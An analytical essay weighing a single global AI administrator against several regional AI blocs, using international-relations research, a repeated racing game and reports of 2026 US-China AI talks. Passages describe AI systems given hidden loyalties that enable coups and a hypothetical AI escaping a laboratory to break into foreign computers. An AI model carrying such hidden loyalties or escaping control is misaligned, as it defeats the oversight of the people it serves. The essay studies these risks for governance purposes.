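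In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that a world with one dominant power lacked the rivalry for leadership behind the largest wars of the past, because the United States was too far ahead for any state to challenge it. Weaker states also had less reason to compete with one another for security. He expected American dominance to last, partly because any country in Europe or Asia that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours long before it worried the more distant United States.

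Nuno Monteiro argued in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that having only one great power rules out wars between great powers but makes wars more likely between that power and small states, and among small states. A small state that defies the only great power has no rival great power to protect it. It may therefore seek nuclear weapons, and the great power may attack to stop it. This is close to Mouffe's reasoning, although she was explaining terrorism rather than war.

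Monteiro compared the years since 1816:

| World | Share of years that great powers spent at war | Yearly chance of a new war involving a great power |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers | 18% | 4.2% |
| Two | 16% | 3.4% |
| One | 59% | 18.2% |

The last row is based on one country's four wars in 22 years, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Other American presidents might have fought fewer, so the figures may reflect decisions in Washington as much as polarity. The first row includes both world wars, which killed well over 70 million people, so Mouffe's preference looks good by the number of wars but very bad by the number of deaths. Wohlforth and Monteiro therefore disagree less about the facts than about which wars matter most.

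In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller argued that international orders (groups of states that accept common rules and usually a common leader) tend to keep the peace among their members but make conflict with rival orders more likely. Regional AI orders might do the same, especially if two of them tried to recruit the countries between them.

Recent events do not settle the dispute. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records begin in 1946. Most of these were civil wars with local causes, so they are hard to blame on the decline of American dominance. Scholars also disagree about whether that dominance has ended. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in 2023 that the world was still not multipolar, because only China came close to American power.

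This research is only a rough guide to a world government. Under American dominance, nearly 200 states kept their independence, and small states could refuse American demands and fight the United States. A global administrator would leave no independent states, so its dangers are closer to those described in the studies of rebellion. Regional AI orders would form a familiar kind of multipolar world, but with faster weapons.

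### What one decision-maker can prevent

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on more than the risk of ordinary war. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been good for humanity or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

One of Bostrom's examples of a technology that could destroy civilization is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home from glass, metal and a battery. Governments would then have to stop every would-be bomber in advance. Another example is a weapon that gives a large advantage to whichever state strikes first. Two governments that both want peace might still attack, because each fears that the other is about to. Bostrom thinks a world with such technologies could protect itself only with very close policing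 of individuals and an effective way to make states cooperate. He takes the danger of tyranny seriously and doesn't conclude that people should build such a system now.

A singleton would remove the fear of a first strike, because it would have no equal to strike it. It would also remove the race between rival AI developers. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team can gain speed by neglecting safety, and the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each one dislikes the idea of another winning. The danger can also grow when teams know how capable their rivals are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team that doesn't know may hope it's ahead.

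This is a serious argument against Mouffe's several powers, since every new bloc would be another team in the race. But a ruler with no rival, though free to be careful, may still be careless or unwise. The transition to a single administrator could also be dangerous. States that expected one AI to govern everyone would have a strong reason to make sure it was theirs, so they might start racing to build it, even though a single administrator was supposed to end the race.

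### What one decision-maker can ruin

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, asked in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) whether Western countries should merge their leading efforts to build an AI that matches humans at most work. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure whether one project would be easier to protect from theft. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, and mainly for this reason they leaned against a merger. A global project would include China, so it would remove the worry about a race with China but concentrate power even more.

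*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes the worst result. People who seize a state have always needed soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep the government running, and coups often fail because these people refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle. The danger is greatest when systems are loyal to the head of an institution, when a developer has given them a hidden loyalty that others cannot detect, or when only a few people can use the most capable ones. A hidden loyalty could also pass to a system's successor if AI did most of the work of building it.

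Suppose that a small group has a 2 per cent chance of capturing any given AI government. With a single administrator, that is the chance that a small group captures the world. With five blocs whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one is captured is almost 10 per cent, but the other four would usually remain to resist it and take in refugees. A single administrator therefore makes a coup less likely but more damaging. This is the reverse of the comparison for armed conflict, where several blocs had the rarer but worse disaster, because war between them was less likely and more damaging than a revolt against one ruler.

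The advantage of five blocs depends on their systems being different. If they all adapted the same model, a loyalty hidden in that model could affect all five. A captured bloc might also use its army to capture the rest.

A single order also removes alternatives. Jared Diamond illustrates this in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) with the history of ocean voyages. When China's rulers turned against them in the fifteenth century, their decision stopped the whole empire's fleets. In Europe, Columbus could take his plan to another court after the king of Portugal refused it. If a global AI administrator rejected a useful medicine or a better way to run schools, nobody would be free to try it and show that the administrator was wrong. But the example also counts against having several orders, because Europe's many courts spent much of the next four centuries at war with one another.

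### Can a promise hold without a judge?

Mouffe would have the blocs rely on practical agreements that no higher authority enforces. A simple game shows when that could work. In each round, two blocs each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. Each cell gives the first bloc's gain, then the second's.

| | Second bloc is careful | Second bloc is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **First bloc is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
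| **First bloc is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the blocs play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both then get 2, although both would prefer 3. A judge could solve the problem by punishing any bloc that raced.

The blocs may not need a judge if they play repeatedly. Suppose each agrees to be careful until it discovers that the other has broken the agreement, after which it goes fast forever. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a bloc gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3/(1 − *d*). A bloc that breaks it unnoticed for *k* rounds gets 4 in each of those rounds and 2 in every later one, which is worth (4(1 − *dᵏ*) + 2*dᵏ*)/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as breaking it when *dᵏ* is at least 1/2.

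| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Longest undetected breach that the agreement can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds |

If a round lasts a month and *d* is 0.9, the blocs need to discover a breach within six months. Each can punish the other by returning to the race, and the fear of this is enough to deter both from breaking the agreement. Mouffe is therefore right that an agreement can hold without a judge, provided that the blocs care enough about the future and each can see what the other is doing.

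But the loser of an AI race may have no way to punish the winner. If one breach wins permanently and gives the racer a payoff of 4 in every later round, racing beats care however patient the blocs are. With *d* at 0.9, even a 25 per cent chance that the racer has won for good by the time the other side notices means the agreement can survive only three rounds of undetected racing instead of six. If the chance is 50 per cent or more, the agreement cannot hold at all.

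Mistakes can also end an agreement. If the blocs wrongly believe they have discovered a breach once in every 20 rounds, and they punish breaches permanently, their agreement will last 20 rounds on average. They could instead punish each other for a few rounds and then try again, but a milder punishment makes cheating more tempting.

Adding blocs also increases the amount of monitoring needed. Two blocs form one pair, while five form ten, with different suspicions within each pair. Mouffe wants several regional units, so monitoring would be harder in her world than it was for the United States and the Soviet Union.

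### Deterring a bid to win for good

If one side might win permanently by committing a breach, the other side needs a way to stop it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes sabotage. They compare the result to nuclear deterrence and call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

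A state that believes AI will soon give a rival lasting dominance could spy on the rival's project, then disrupt the training with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since every power would know this, none would expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and each would have a reason to negotiate. In the racing game, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the chance that breaching an agreement wins permanently, so the agreement can survive even if breaches take longer to detect.

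The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect. An AI project has no obvious moment at which it becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. A nervous government might attack a project that was no threat, or miss a real threat that a rival had hidden among ordinary data centres. Deterrence could therefore make war more likely even if it made a race less likely, since a government whose project was sabotaged might retaliate against cities.

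It also assumes that governments control their own systems. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since questioned this. In an essay of 22 November 2026, which VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. A threat to bomb data centres may persuade a government to hold back, but it doesn't help that government control its AI.

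Mouffe would have reason to be uneasy about a peace that depends on powers threatening to wreck each other's data centres. Such powers are cautious enemies rather than what she calls adversaries, who accept each other's right to disagree.

### What would inspectors have to see?

In the game, a bloc is either careful or fast, and the only difficulty is noticing in time when it is fast. Real inspectors would first have to know what counts as fast. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests how they might check large training runs. Advanced chips would occasionally store a kind of fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would give the inspectors a record of every large run, and the inspectors would examine a sample of chips. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would reveal a secret run.

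This could work fairly well for big projects, which need many chips that few factories can make. It would be much less effective at detecting a new algorithm that achieved the same result with a tenth of the chips. It also wouldn't reveal what a laboratory did with a model after training it, such as using it to develop its successor.

Inspectors could learn more by working inside the laboratories, but a government might fear that they were stealing its methods. Under the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, inspectors who revealed how capable a rival was could also encourage the other side to cut corners on safety. It would be safer for them to report whether each bloc was keeping its promises and say as little as possible about how far ahead it was.

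### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, they held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it "AI".

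On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, but said their interests would not always coincide. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no promise to slow AI development.

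Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which military operations the agreement covers.

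All this fits Mouffe's idea of practical agreements between powers that do not share a political system. Neither side gave up any authority, and Trump used his visit to reject "any form of globalist regulation". But in terms of the racing game, the two countries have not yet promised to be careful, so inspectors have nothing to verify.

The incident channel could still help with mistakes. If an American AI escaped from a laboratory and broke into Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. How much the channel would help depends on who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Public statements had not specified either shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how capable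 its AI had become.

The two governments planned to hold the next round of AI talks on 27 November, as 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but they kept competing. Days before the summit, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, and Beijing threatened to respond, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has two years left in office, so that is a poor basis for a long agreement. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. Neither government therefore has much reason to put much weight on later rounds.

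### Who will slow down first?

AI companies have asked for more than the two governments have agreed to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he described what this would involve. He wants the American government to be able to halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain. He also wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train later ones, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

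On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with new safeguards before a system crosses each threshold. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose to those that hurry. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI had paused the training of most of its capable models in September and said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

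This is the racing game played by companies, which, unlike states, are under a government. The American government could punish the one that raced, and some of the companies are now asking it to do so, even though they know one another's work well and compete in the same market every day. Their request suggests that promises alone are not enough when the lead is only a few months, which counts somewhat against Mouffe's confidence in agreements without a judge.

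Without waiting for a law, Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that 14 days is absurdly short. He compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, as he imagines they might, the waits would add 84 days in all.

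A short wait can still test whether outsiders can verify a promise. Nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell whether its researchers had used a new model on the tenth day, but an independent evaluator working inside the company might. Amodei wants a law that requires such evaluators. OpenAI has also suggested tracking how well its models predict text before developers train them for particular uses, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. That could help people see how quickly models were improving, if they could trust the companies' own measurements, but it would not show whether anyone had been careful.

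In September, China's foreign ministry rejected the American companies' appeals to slow down and warned against spreading panic, according to *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能"共同风险"* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Chinese specialists took a similar view at a forum in Hong Kong after the essays of 30 November. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reporting but no general limit on progress.

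These specialists also had reason to be suspicious. Amodei's second essay supports bills to tighten American controls on chip exports. He can argue that a secure lead would give American companies time to be careful. To Beijing, a slowdown combined with tighter controls may look like a request to stay behind. A freeze benefits the leading country more than the one catching up, so the two sides might not value mutual care equally, although the racing game assumes they do.

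Even so, specialists in the two countries agree on quite a lot. The Chinese experts favoured cooperating with the United States on safety. Both sides want standards for dangerous systems and want serious incidents to be reported. An agreement on these measures would be easier to reach than a shared limit on the speed of AI development, but it would do less to stop the race.

### Would the inspectors become the judge?

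An agreement on either subject would probably need inspectors, but the states could inspect each other instead of setting up a separate inspectorate. This matters because Mouffe rejects an authority above the states with the force to settle their disputes, and a separate inspectorate might look like the first step towards one. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could each visit the other country's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Mouffe says such agreements are always precarious, and this one was. The visits stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

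A standing inspectorate can also leave the decisions to others, helping the parties notice a breach sooner while each decides how to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but it has no army. In March 2003, its director told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded two weeks later. The strongest state could ignore the inspectors, so they were not a global hegemon.

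An AI inspectorate could acquire much more power than that without anybody calling it a judge. Somebody would have to update the definition of a dangerous training run as technology changed. If the inspectors did this alone, they would be writing the law. Manufacturers might also build chips that stop working without a regular digital permit. Whoever issued the permits could shut down a bloc's data centres in minutes, and with them its hospitals and power grids. If the inspectorate issued them, it would have the coercive power of Bobbio's judge without needing soldiers.

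The blocs could prevent this by keeping the permits for their own chips and rewriting the definitions together every year. The inspectorate would only publish its findings. It would probably need AI to read the records of millions of chips, so each bloc should check the results with its own system. Otherwise, both might come to depend on a single system to determine who had cheated.

These limits slow the response to a breach, because governments need time to read a report, argue about it and respond. Mouffe's case against a judge is therefore weakest when a breach can bring an advantage quickly. If the advantage takes years to arrive, governments have time to respond, and Mouffe's precarious agreements may be good enough. But if AI systems that improve their own successors could give one bloc a permanent lead within weeks, a published report would come too late. The blocs would then have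 to let someone stop a suspicious project at once, rely on sabotage, or race each other.
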